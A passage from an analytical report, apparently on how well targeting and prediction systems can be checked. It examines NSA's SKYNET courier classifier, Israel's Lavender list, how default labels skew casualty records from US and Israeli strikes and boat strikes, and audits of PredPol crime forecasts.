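Ball's doubt may still apply to the random phones. The NSA mentions 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in testing, but does not make clear whether they were the same phones. A random forest can come close to memorising its training examples. If it had learned that the test phones belonged to non-couriers, it would rarely flag them, and the false alarm rate among other Pakistanis would be higher than the reported 0.18 or 0.008 per cent.

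Ball put the criticism more mildly to SC Magazine, calling the random forest a good algorithm but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate. This milder criticism holds even if the analysts kept the training and test phones separate, because seven similar phones would still not be a representative sample.

### Agreement with earlier suspicion

The NSA also ran the classifiers on all 55 million phones. It had no true labels for these, so it counted how many of the highest-ranked phones were already "tasked", meaning selected for surveillance. It expected 500 randomly chosen phones to include 0.64 tasked ones, or about one phone in 800. The top 500 from the random forest trained on the known couriers contained 5 tasked phones. Adding the extra training phones raised this to 21, and raised the count in the top 100 from 1 to 6.

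The result is far above chance, which is some evidence that the classifier had learned a pattern in whom the NSA was watching. The test did not measure whether those people were couriers. The Intercept (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". A Pakistani intelligence officer might travel much as a courier does, and flagging one would count as a success in this test.

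The NSA's reasons for watching a phone may also have overlapped with the features the classifier used. In the NSA's second *SKYNET* presentation (published in 2015), analysts ask who has travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back, who swaps handsets often and who only receives calls. If analysts chose phones to watch because of such habits, a classifier trained on travel and call patterns would tend to rank those phones highly whether or not the suspicion was correct. Tasking is a proxy label, so the check measures agreement with earlier suspicion.

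The slides do not show whether the analysts removed the training phones before ranking the 55 million. The NSA was probably watching its known couriers, and perhaps many of the phones named in its reports on couriers. If the training phones stayed in the ranking, some of the 5 and some of the 21 may be phones the classifier had trained on.

The other 479 phones in the top 500 had no recorded status. If none of them belonged to a courier, precision among the 500 was at most 4 per cent. If all of them did, it could have been as high as 100 per cent. The analysts took the 21 tasked phones as a sign that they were "on the right track", and presented untasked phones with interesting travel patterns as discoveries. Finding almost no tasked phones would have been evidence against the classifier, but the test could not show that any individual phone was an error. The analysts called the results preliminary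 and wrote that the number of tasked phones was "hopefully indicative" of good performance in practice.

### The Al Jazeera bureau chief

The slides give one named example of a high score. The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. The Intercept reports that Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

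Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders and received bin Laden's taped messages for broadcast. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan describes reporters as go-betweens for parties that do not talk to each other. Letters found in bin Laden's compound indicate that al-Qaeda was comfortable dealing with Zaidan as a journalist, and that bin Laden worried someone might use Zaidan's belongings to track a meeting.

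The slide also gives Zaidan's number in a US government database of more than one million people with suspected links to terrorism. The Intercept infers that the government had a file on the journalist before SKYNET scored him. A test that used the database as its ground truth would therefore count him as a true positive, although he would be a false positive if the test used actual membership and his denial is true.

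Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, observe that the classification was not utterly wrong, because a reporter who interviews bin Laden is "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense. They doubt that any classification technique could tell from such data whether someone reports on the group or works for it. The NSA was looking for people who behaved like couriers, and Zaidan fit that description well, but it was an error to treat his behaviour as evidence of his role.

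### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In the Guardian, Martin Robbins responded to the Ars Technica article by arguing that nobody had shown a link between SKYNET and drone strikes. According to the summary of his reply in Gerwitz's *Bureaucratic Agency* (2016), the flagged people were leads for tracking the organisation and were unlikely to be targets themselves, and the slides presented the programme as an experiment. The NSA's second presentation fits this account, since it lists courier models as one input among many and describes a person analysing the resulting travel reports.

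Zaidan later sued the US government, alleging that it had put him on a kill list. According to Courthouse News, the judge called that claim "mere speculation" and found nothing in the complaint connecting SKYNET to such a list. The judge was deciding whether the complaint alleged enough for the case to proceed, and did not determine how the government had used the scores.

The figure of 99,000 false positives is an estimate of how many phones would pass one threshold in an experiment. The NSA chose that threshold to compare classifiers, and when its analysts looked at actual phones, they looked at the top 500. Nothing in the slides supports treating the 99,000 as a count of people in danger of attack. There is still some reason for concern, because the former NSA director Michael Hayden said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and The Intercept reports that other leaked documents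 show metadata helping to identify drone targets.

### Lavender and the hand-checked sample

The Lavender figure comes from *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The army designed Lavender to mark suspected members, including junior ones, of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

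About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred flagged people and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man.

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and it described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. But a report in the NZ Herald describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Even if the military's description is right, somebody had to decide which database entries were enough to put a person on a target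 list, and that rule would need testing in the same way.

Little evidence supports the 90 per cent figure. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the two outlets' reports do not independently confirm each other. The exact sample size and the reviewers' criteria are not public.

If the account is correct, the reviewers drew their sample from people Lavender had flagged, so the 10 per cent "error rate" is the share of the list that was wrong, and the precision is 90 per cent. On a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people would be listed despite having no affiliation.

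A sample of a few hundred is large enough to estimate such a share fairly well. For 300 cases, of which 270 are correct, the usual 95 per cent interval is:

0.90 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.90 ± 0.034

Precision would therefore lie between about 87 and 93 per cent, and the number of people wrongly listed between about 2,400 and 5,000. With a sample of 200 cases, the precision interval widens to 86 to 94 per cent. These intervals account only for random sampling error. They assume that the reviewers judged every case correctly and that the sample came from the list the army later used.

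If Lavender scored about 2.3 million people and wrongly flagged 3,700, its false positive rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to the 0.18 per cent of SKYNET's first random forest. Yet Lavender's precision was 90 per cent, while SKYNET's would have been about 0.5 per cent if there were 1,000 couriers. Most of the difference comes from the base rate, since people affiliated with Hamas made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than al-Qaeda couriers did of Pakistan's.

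### What the sample could not show

The reviewers checked only flagged people, so they could not tell how many people with the affiliation the system missed. At 90 per cent precision, a list of 37,000 contains 33,300 people with the affiliation. The reviewers' sample would look the same whether 40,000 people in Gaza had the affiliation, in which case the system missed 17 per cent of them, or 60,000 did, in which case it missed 45 per cent.

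The result also applies only to the threshold in use when the reviewers drew the sample. Abraham's sources say that the threshold and the definition of "Hamas operative" changed during the war. Suppose the reviewers found 90 per cent precision for a list of 20,000 names, and the army then lowered the threshold to add 17,000 names, half of them members. Precision would fall to 72 per cent, but officers might go on citing the old figure. Even if the threshold stayed the same, 90 per cent would be an average over the list. People just above the threshold are normally less likely to be members than people with the highest scores, so an officer considering a low-scoring name could not assume a 90 per cent chance of being right.

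The army had reasons to lower the threshold. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts a newspaper report that about 48 hours into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. These totals show a strong demand for more targets, but they include buildings and other sites, so they do not prove that the army lowered Lavender's threshold. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy.

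Ben Daniel argues that better accuracy in each strike can still lead to more harm if it makes many more strikes possible. For example, a hand-made list of 1,000 people with an error rate of 20 per cent wrongly includes 200 people, while a list of 37,000 with an error rate of 10 per cent wrongly includes 3,700.

The 90 per cent figure may also depend on a broad definition of affiliation with Hamas. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the army's data scientists, said that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. Lavender may therefore have learned to flag people whose phone habits resembled those of civil defence workers. The reviewers checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which may include rescue workers employed by the Hamas-run government. If the reviewers counted such workers as correct identifications, fewer than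 90 per cent of the people listed were lawful targets under any definition that protects civil defence workers.

Reviewers can also repeat the system's mistakes if they rely on the same records. Abraham reports that Lavender sometimes flagged people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. A reviewer who looks up the name or the phone may find the militant's file and confirm the match. Suppose 75 of every 100 flagged people are members, and reviewers confirm all 75 but also 15 of the other 25 because of the same misleading records. They will report a precision of 90 per cent, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around that wrong answer. Reviewers may also make the opposite error if they find no evidence against a real member who has been careful.

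The 20-second check of the target's sex would remove few of these errors. It could catch a woman the system had mistaken for a militant, but not a man wrongly listed because of his phone or nickname. Even if half of the 3,700 wrongly listed people were women and officers removed all of those women, precision would rise only from 90 to about 95 per cent.

Later criticism has addressed law as well as error rates. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviews the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. The Israeli military would still have a duty to verify each target if the list's precision turned out to be 93 per cent instead of 87.

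Finally, the sample covered names on a list, so it could not show whether the person carrying a listed man's phone was that man. Abraham's sources said that the army usually attacked listed men at home, often at night with their families present. If each strike killed the listed person and four relatives who did not belong to an armed group, only 18 per cent of the dead would be members of one, even with 90 per cent precision and no mistakes about who was carrying each phone.

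## What do strike records show about who was killed?

Armed forces usually record how many fighters and civilians their strikes killed. These records are a weak test of a hostile-intent classifier because many of the dead were never identified, and officials labelled them by applying a default rule. Depending on the rule, the same strikes can yield a very low or a very high share of civilians.

### Attacks on people without names

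In Pakistan's tribal areas, the CIA carried out many signature strikes, which targeted unidentified people based on their behaviour. Analysts used drones to watch people and looked for links to known militants. The agency could fire if the behaviour and contacts matched a pattern it associated with militancy. A former official said that up to half of the strikes in Pakistan in 2009 and 2010 were signature strikes, according to Newser's summary of a 2013 NBC News report.

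The CIA has not published its patterns or any test of them. In 2012 The New York Times described a dispute inside the government about whether the patterns were strict enough. Sceptics pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bombmakers or farmers. In farming country, a rule based on that sign alone would mostly pick out farmers. President Barack Obama tightened the rules for strikes in May 2013, but the CIA could continue to target unknown people in Pakistan even if they posed no imminent threat, according to a post from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

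After a strike, analysts try to work out how many people died and who they were. According to the Director of National Intelligence, they use video, informants, intercepted communications, satellite and map data, accounts from local officials and press reports. A signature strike is harder to assess than an attack on a named person, because the behaviour that prompted it may be the only evidence about the dead. If analysts label them as militants because of that behaviour, the record will match the decision to attack even if they were all civilians.

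### The American figures for 2009 to 2015

In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence published totals for American counterterrorism strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and December 2015.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Strikes | 473 |
| Combatants killed, by the government's count | 2,372 to 2,581 |
| Non-combatants killed, by the government's count | 64 to 116 |
| Non-combatants killed, by outside organisations' estimates | just over 200 to just over 900 |

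By the government's figures, 2 to 5 per cent of the dead were non-combatants. If the government's total for all deaths is about right, the outside estimates imply a share of 7 to 37 per cent.

The government attributes the gap mainly to its better information. Its analysts often watched a place before the attack and could see how many people were there and what they were doing, while outside organisations depend on press reports and some field research. The government also argues that armed groups plant false stories in the local media, which some outsiders use for their counts. Both points are reasonable, although the government concedes that nobody can establish precise numbers where investigators cannot safely go.

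Outside organisations have sources that the government may lack. A researcher who reaches a village can ask neighbours what a dead man did for a living, which drone footage may not show. But the government published only totals covering seven years and several countries, not a list of incidents. If researchers count ten civilians in one village and the government counts the same ten as combatants, neither side can identify the disagreement and compare evidence.

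Critics also suspected that the government was labelling unidentified men as combatants. In May 2012 The New York Times reported, citing administration officials, that the government in effect counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. Counterterrorism officials defended this by saying that people in an area of known militant activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, were probably up to no good. In its 2016 statement the government denied treating all such men as combatants and said it counted people as non-combatants when it had too little evidence about them.

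The denial alone does not contradict the newspaper. The reported practice had an exception for men whom later intelligence cleared, so a government that followed it could truthfully say it did not count *all* military-age males as combatants. The statement about insufficient evidence is harder to reconcile with the 2012 report, because under it an unidentified man is a non-combatant by default. Reviewers may have changed their practice in between, since the Director of National Intelligence says the procedures "evolved over time". Or they may have regarded being near a militant as sufficient evidence. The number of people of unknown status among the 64 to 116 would help, but the government did not publish it.

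### How a default rule changes the result

Suppose a series of strikes kills 100 people. Investigators show that 12 were fighters and 8 were civilians, but cannot determine whether the other 80 were fighters or civilians.

| Treatment of the 80 unknown dead | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as fighters | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| Count them as civilians | 12 | 88 | 88% |
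| Leave them out | 12 | 8 | 40% |

The true share could be anywhere from 8 to 88 per cent, because investigators could not resolve 80 per cent of the deaths. The figure of 40 per cent is right only if the unknown dead resemble the known ones. They may not, because some kinds of people are easier to identify than others. A small child is obviously a civilian, for example, and an armed group may publicly mourn a commander.

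The default also affects what an agency gains by investigating. Suppose investigators later resolve 40 of the 80 unknown cases, finding 20 fighters and 20 civilians. The reported civilian share rises from 8 to 28 per cent if the agency counts unknown people as fighters, and falls from 88 to 68 per cent if it counts them as civilians. Under the fighter default, investigating the unknown dead can never lower the reported civilian share, and an agency that investigated nobody would report no civilian deaths.

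### Operation Haymaker

The clearest published example of a fighter default comes from Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* draws on leaked military slides about the campaign and an interview with the intelligence source who supplied them. According to the source, every mission began as an attempt to find one particular person, so these were not signature strikes. The military called the capture or death of that person a *jackpot*, and it labelled other people it killed *EKIA*, for "enemy killed in action".

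During five months in 2012 the campaign included 27 ground raids and 27 airstrikes.

| | 27 raids | 27 airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| People captured | 61 | none reported |
| People killed | 2 | 155, labelled EKIA |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
| "Success rate" (targets divided by missions) | 48% | 70% |
| Targets as a share of people captured or killed | 21% | 12% |

The last row is calculated from the others, assuming the 155 include the 19 intended targets. The slides don't make this clear, and if the 19 are not part of the 155, the share falls to 11 per cent.

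By the military's measure, airstrikes were more successful than raids. But that measure covers only the target, so a strike that killed the target and twenty other people scored the same as one that killed the target alone. The strikes' 70 per cent success rate greatly overstates their precision, because roughly seven in eight of the dead were not the people the military was looking for.

Some or all of the other 136 people killed may also have been fighters. A Taliban commander is likely to spend time with other fighters, so an attack on him may kill several lawful targets whose names the attacker never knew. If the 19 targets were all fighters, the civilian share of the 155 deaths could be anything from zero, as the military's label implies, to 88 per cent.

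According to The Intercept's source, the military labelled each dead person an EKIA unless evidence proved that the person was not a military-age male or was not an unlawful combatant. This account comes from one anonymous critic of the programme, and Special Operations Command in Afghanistan declined to comment. The source thought that most of the unnamed dead in Haymaker were men or teenage boys, killed in groups because the intelligence suggested that the target might be among them.

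One slide describes a November 2012 drone strike on a man whom analysts had matched to the phone of Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The military recorded one EKIA (enemy killed in action) while it was still waiting for confirmation that the man was Munib. Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the previous day. NATO may have been disguising the drone strike as a ground operation. But if the announcement was accurate, the drone killed somebody else, and the military had recorded him as an enemy.

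Raids produce better evidence because soldiers can question captives, check their identities and release those captured by mistake. Of the 61 people captured, 48 were not the intended targets. If an aircraft had bombed the same buildings, many of those 48 would probably have died and been recorded as EKIA. The Intercept does not report what the questioning revealed, so readers cannot use these raids to estimate how many people near a target were fighters. The military could have estimated this from its interrogation files, but the result might not hold for airstrikes, because soldiers may have chosen raids for different kinds of places.

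A mistaken attack can also lead someone falsely labeled a militant to become one. The Intercept describes Haji Matin, a timber trader in the Korengal Valley. A business rival falsely told the Americans that he was a militant. The Americans bombed his home and killed several members of his family, and Matin became a formidable insurgent leader. A tester who scored the original tip by what Matin did later would count it as correct.

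### What the CIA and the Pentagon wrote in their own files

Leaked internal files can show how officials labelled the dead before combining the categories into public totals. In *Obama's drone war kills 'others,' not just al Qaida leaders*, written for the newspaper group McClatchy, Landay (2013) analysed classified American intelligence reports on CIA strikes in Pakistan. The administration had said it targeted only senior leaders of al-Qaeda and allied groups who were planning attacks. But according to the reports, the agency classified hundreds of the dead as lower-level Afghan and Pakistani militants or only as "other" militants.

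NBC News obtained some of the same files and published an analysis two months later. The files covered 114 strikes, according to a second post from the Council on Foreign Relations. Reason's *Reports*, which relays NBC's findings, says the strikes took place between September 2010 and October 2011 and that about a quarter of the dead were "other militants", the CIA's term for people whose group it could not determine. Newser reports that about 600 people died and that the agency recorded one of them as a civilian, a figure that a former State Department adviser called "just not believable".

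A quarter of 600 is about 150 people. Assuming the other labels were right, civilians made up about 0.2 per cent of the dead if all of these people were militants of some kind, and about 25 per cent if none were. The CIA may have had good grounds for thinking someone was a militant without knowing which group he fought for, so the higher figure is an upper limit.

In the totals that the government published in 2016, the highest figure for non-combatants was 116, covering seven years and every country included. That figure was meant to include people of uncertain status, yet NBC's files contain 150 "other militants" from 14 months in Pakistan alone. If the 2016 totals include the CIA's strikes, the government's reviewers must have counted at least some of these people as combatants. The reviewers may have had new intelligence or may have accepted the CIA's original judgment, but the published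 figures don't show which.

The journalists could compare the government's public claims with its private records, but they could not check whether those records were accurate. They also had only some of the files, and the body counts were uncertain. One report listed seven to ten dead and another 20 to 22. Still, the agency did not label every victim a militant. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, notes that the documents McClatchy obtained confirm the deaths of women and children in a 2008 strike on the family of the militant leader Jalaluddin Haqqani.

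In 2021 The New York Times published an investigation by Azmat Khan that checked some records on the ground. Khan used information requests and lawsuits to obtain more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian deaths, most of them from the air war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and visited about 100 of the places attacked. Special operations forces had reported killing 85 fighters near the Syrian village of Tokhar in July 2016. The newspaper found that they had bombed houses where farming families were sheltering, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

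Visits like these can prove that particular labels were wrong, but they cannot provide an error rate for the whole air war. The Pentagon opened a file only when somebody reported civilian casualties. If a strike killed an unarmed man and nobody reported it, he stayed in the record as a fighter and there was no file. The sites Khan visited were also not a random sample of strikes.

### Israel's database of dead fighters

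A record built from names avoids some of these problems. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. The database lists 47,653 people whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to the investigation's sources, the army compiled the list from the groups' captured documents, which the journalists could not verify.

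By May 2025 the directorate had marked 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead. For each certain death, officers had attached a specific piece of intelligence. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had counted about 53,000 deaths in all. The journalists subtracted the dead fighters from this total:

1 − (7,330 + 1,570) / 53,000 = 0.83

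If only the certain deaths count as fighters, the civilian share is 86 per cent.

This calculation uses a civilian default, because it treats everyone outside the directorate's list of dead fighters as a civilian. The sources acknowledged that the list omits members whose bodies nobody could identify, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Such omissions would make 83 per cent too high. The ministry's total may also be too low, perhaps by tens of thousands, because it omits deaths that nobody has recorded, and if most of these were civilians the true share would be higher. (Statisticians can estimate unrecorded deaths by comparing overlapping lists of the dead.)

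Israeli officials had claimed at different times that the army killed two civilians, or only one, for every militant. One way to test the figure is to calculate how many dead fighters the database would have to be missing for either ratio to be correct.

| Fighters among 53,000 dead | Basis | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Certain deaths in the database | 86% |
| 8,900 | Certain and probable deaths | 83% |
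| 17,667 | Needed for two civilians per fighter | 67% |
| 26,500 | Needed for one civilian per fighter | 50% |

The two-to-one ratio can be right only if the directorate missed about half of the fighters the army killed, and the one-to-one ratio only if it missed two-thirds. That is possible in principle, since many bodies lay under rubble, but it would mean the army knew the names of only a minority of the fighters it had killed.

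Israel's higher public figures came partly from an older method. An official security source told the journalists that early in the war the army had relied on commanders' own counts of the terrorists they had killed. The army's Southern Command used this method, without a list of names, to estimate that about 17,000 militants had died. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". In one case a battalion in Rafah killed around 100 people and recorded all of them as terrorists, although one of its officers said that all but two had been unarmed. This suggests that the battalion did not check whether the dead were militants, but it doesn't prove that the unarmed people were civilians, because an unarmed person can still be a member of an armed group.

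The army confirmed that the database exists. It did not dispute the figures in its first reply to the journalists. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it called the figures incorrect without explaining why.

The 83 per cent includes civilians who died alongside correctly identified fighters, so it does not measure the accuracy of Lavender or any other targeting system. The list of names could, however, help estimate the share of members that Lavender missed. If about 33,300 of the people it flagged were members, as the reported 90 per cent precision implies, and the 47,653 names were the complete membership, Lavender missed about 30 per cent of members. This is only a rough illustration, because the army's two lists may define membership differently and come from different dates. The army has both lists and could compare them name by name.

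### The Pentagon's report on 2025

Congress requires the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, to report each year on the civilians its operations kill. Its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries to three airstrikes in Yemen in 2025, during a campaign against the Houthi movement.

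| Strike | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |

The department's description of the Saada strike reverses the figures, giving 47 killed and 68 injured. The department's own total is consistent only with 68 deaths. Human Rights Watch identifies the site as a migrant detention centre.

Only some of these deaths could reflect a mistake about who or what was a lawful target. Central Command said at the time that its attack on Ras Isa was aimed at a source of fuel for the Houthis (Finley, 2026, *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year*). The military hit its intended target, the port, and killed people who were there. At Saada, the attackers may have mistaken the detention centre for a military site, but the department does not explain why they chose it.

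In all three cases, investigators used intelligence, images and public reports, but did not interview witnesses or visit the site. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) compares the department's count with that of the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group that recorded at least 238 civilian deaths in the same campaign. The gap may narrow, because the military is still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen.

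The department counts civilian casualties when it judges that an incident "more likely than not" caused them. Applying this standard to each incident separately can produce a misleading total. Suppose reviewers examine 100 strikes, each of which killed one person, and correctly judge in each case that there is a 40 per cent chance the person was a civilian. They will record no civilian deaths, although about 40 of the dead were probably civilians. Adding up the probabilities would give a better estimate of the total.

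New evidence can change a label many years later. Africa Command had already acknowledged that a 2018 airstrike near El Burr in Somalia killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent new information, it re-examined the video with new methods, interviewed more people and concluded that a teenage boy killed in the strike had also been a civilian. Such reviews need staff, and Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* describes a finding by the Pentagon's inspector general that the department was violating its own civilian harm policy as its capacity for this work shrank. With fewer investigators, the military will leave more of its original labels uncorrected.

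### The boat strikes and the people who survived

American attacks on alleged drug boats began in September 2025. In *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026) count at least 249 deaths and 81 destroyed vessels. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Military Executes Two People in Caribbean Boat Strike* that another attack killed two people on 5 December 2026.

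Southern Command, which directs the attacks, described that boat as a "go-fast vessel" on an established trafficking route. Speed and route are features of a signature, and fast boats on such a route may also carry fishermen or migrants. After a strike on 30 November, the command also cited "confirmed intelligence". It applies a boat's label to everyone on board. It called the six dead "narco-terrorists", but Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reports that it gave no names or nationalities.

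The Department of War found no incident in the 2025 boat strikes that more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Turse reports that the strikes killed more than 120 people, and that a senior officer told a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. Reviewers could accept that possibility and still report no civilian casualties if they judged it less likely than not. They could also report none if they counted every alleged smuggler as a lawful target rather than a civilian. The department refers readers to its law of war manual for the meaning of "civilian" and does not say which reasoning it used.

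Survivors could provide better evidence, but there have been few. In the first attack, on 2 September 2025, a second strike killed two men who had survived the initial one. Two men survived an October 2025 attack on a semi-submersible craft, and the Americans sent them home. Ecuador released one, and CBS News' *Ecuador releases survivor of U.S. strike on alleged "narco sub"* reports that prosecutors had found no evidence he had committed a crime. The other arrived in Colombia sedated and on a ventilator. CNN quotes Colombia's interior minister calling him a "criminal" who would face justice for drug trafficking. The two men had been on the same vessel, so their different treatment may reflect differences between the two countries' prosecutors more than what each man did.

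In June 2026 one strike left two survivors, according to NPR's *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 1, leaves 2 survivors* (2026), and another left six. In both cases Southern Command said it had asked the Coast Guard to start a search. DeCamp's *US Boat Strike Kills Two, Leaves Six ‘Survivors’* (2026) says that many survivors of earlier strikes drowned because rescuers were slow, which means nobody can question them.

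The largest group of people available for questioning came from eight fishing boats that American forces stopped off Ecuador between 28 August and 16 September 2026. The forces accused the boats of refuelling smugglers' boats. Their agreement with Ecuador did not let them attack a boat with its crew aboard, so they removed the crews before sinking the boats. Common Dreams' *All Fishermen Seized in Trump’s Ecuador Boat Strikes Have Walked Free* (2026) reports that nearly 200 men were detained and all have since gone free.

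A judge acquitted 32 of these men in October. Ecuadorinmediato's *Jueza declara inocentes a 32 pescadores de barcos hundidos por Estados Unidos* (2026) notes that prosecutors could still appeal. Raw Story's *'Utterly innocent'* (2026), a reprint of the Common Dreams article, reports that Ecuadorian security officials admitted in court that they had received no evidence from the Americans and collected none themselves. The men's phones contained little more than personal and family photographs. The navy first classified 74 of the fishermen as "shipwreck survivors", and police later reclassified them as people involved in crime. The police reports listed only registration cards and identity papers as evidence.

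These cases come closer to a real test than the records of the dead do, because the same military had accused the men and a court could hear their side. If only a conviction counts as a correct accusation, the precision was zero. But an acquittal shows only that prosecutors did not prove their case, and the Americans may hold intelligence they chose not to share. Men on the same boat were also probably all involved or all innocent, so the sample is effectively eight cases rather than 200. Even if all eight boats were innocent and were a random sample of boats accused in this way, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such boats that were guilty would extend up to 37 per cent.

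The eight boats also differ from those in the lethal strikes, most of which the military accused of carrying drugs, not fuel, so the precision found for the eight does not necessarily apply to the 249 dead. A boat that refuels others must carry far more fuel than its own engines need. If American forces had recorded a search of each of the eight boats before sinking it and given the record to the courts, the judges would have had good evidence of whether it was a refueling boat.

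## What have audits of predictive policing found?

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or scores people for their risk of being involved in it. Its accuracy should be easier to check than that of a target list, because police forces keep records of crimes and arrests, and the people the software flags can usually give their own account. But these records are proxy labels for actual crime, since a crime report usually depends on somebody calling the police, and an arrest depends on where officers go and whom they suspect.

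### A forecast that nobody acted on

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software that marked small squares on a map where a certain type of crime was likely during an upcoming police shift. Independent tests of such software were rare because the companies had not released their raw data (The Markup, 2021). The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, found nearly three years of Geolitica's forecasts on an unprotected server.

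A forecast is hard to score if officers act on it, because their presence may prevent the crime. The Markup therefore needed a police force that had bought the forecasts and ignored them. It found one in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) describes the test, which covered 297 days in 2018:

1. The reporters took 23,760 forecasts and removed the 129 whose squares an officer had visited during the shift.
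2. They enlarged each square from about 500 feet a side to 600, to allow for imprecise addresses.
3. They counted a forecast as correct if police recorded a crime of the right type, inside the square, during the right shift. Each shift lasted more than 11 hours.

| | Robbery or aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts without a patrol | 5,722 | 10,104 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
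| Reported crimes that matched a forecast | 20 | 8 |
| Precision (share of forecasts that were correct) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Miss rate (share of reported crimes not forecast) | 86% | 93% |

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 forecasts across all crime types were correct, or under half a per cent. Precision could never have been high, because the software made far more forecasts than there were crimes. The 20 robberies and assaults it caught matched 32 forecasts, because some forecasts overlapped. With the same overlap, if the software had caught all 139 robberies and assaults, only about 4 per cent of its forecasts for those crimes would have been correct.

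The software's forecasts for Plainfield did about twelve times as well as chance for robbery and aggravated assault, and about twice as well for burglary. Plainfield covers roughly six square miles, or about 465 of the enlarged squares. A square picked at random for one shift would have contained a reported robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05 per cent of the time. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, which is about right for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

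Chance is a weak baseline, however, because reported crime clusters in a few places. Local officers know many of these places. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which used the software and later dropped it, wrote that many officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience.

The result also depends on what counts as a hit and on how much crime goes unreported. If a reported crime of any type makes a forecast correct, precision rises to 18 per cent. In a 2019 federal survey, only 41 per cent of victims of violent crime had told the police. If that rate held everywhere in Plainfield, the true precision for robbery and assault would be about 1.4 per cent, and the miss rate would stay the same.

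### The developers' own trial

PredPol's founders had earlier tested their method against human analysts. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports trials in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the Kent police in England. Two of the seven authors had co-founded PredPol, three sat on its board of advisers, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trials.

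Their algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes. Each square has a constant background rate of crime, and each recent crime raises the rate for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. The expected rate in a square at time *t* is:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the background rate, the *tᵢ* are the times of earlier crimes in that square, θ sets how many further crimes each earlier crime tends to trigger, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. The only inputs are police records of past crimes.

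The algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 squares, 150 metres on each side, for every 12-hour shift. In the "silent" tests, officers did not receive the squares that the researchers scored, so those squares did not direct patrols.

| Share of reported crimes inside the chosen squares | Algorithm | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
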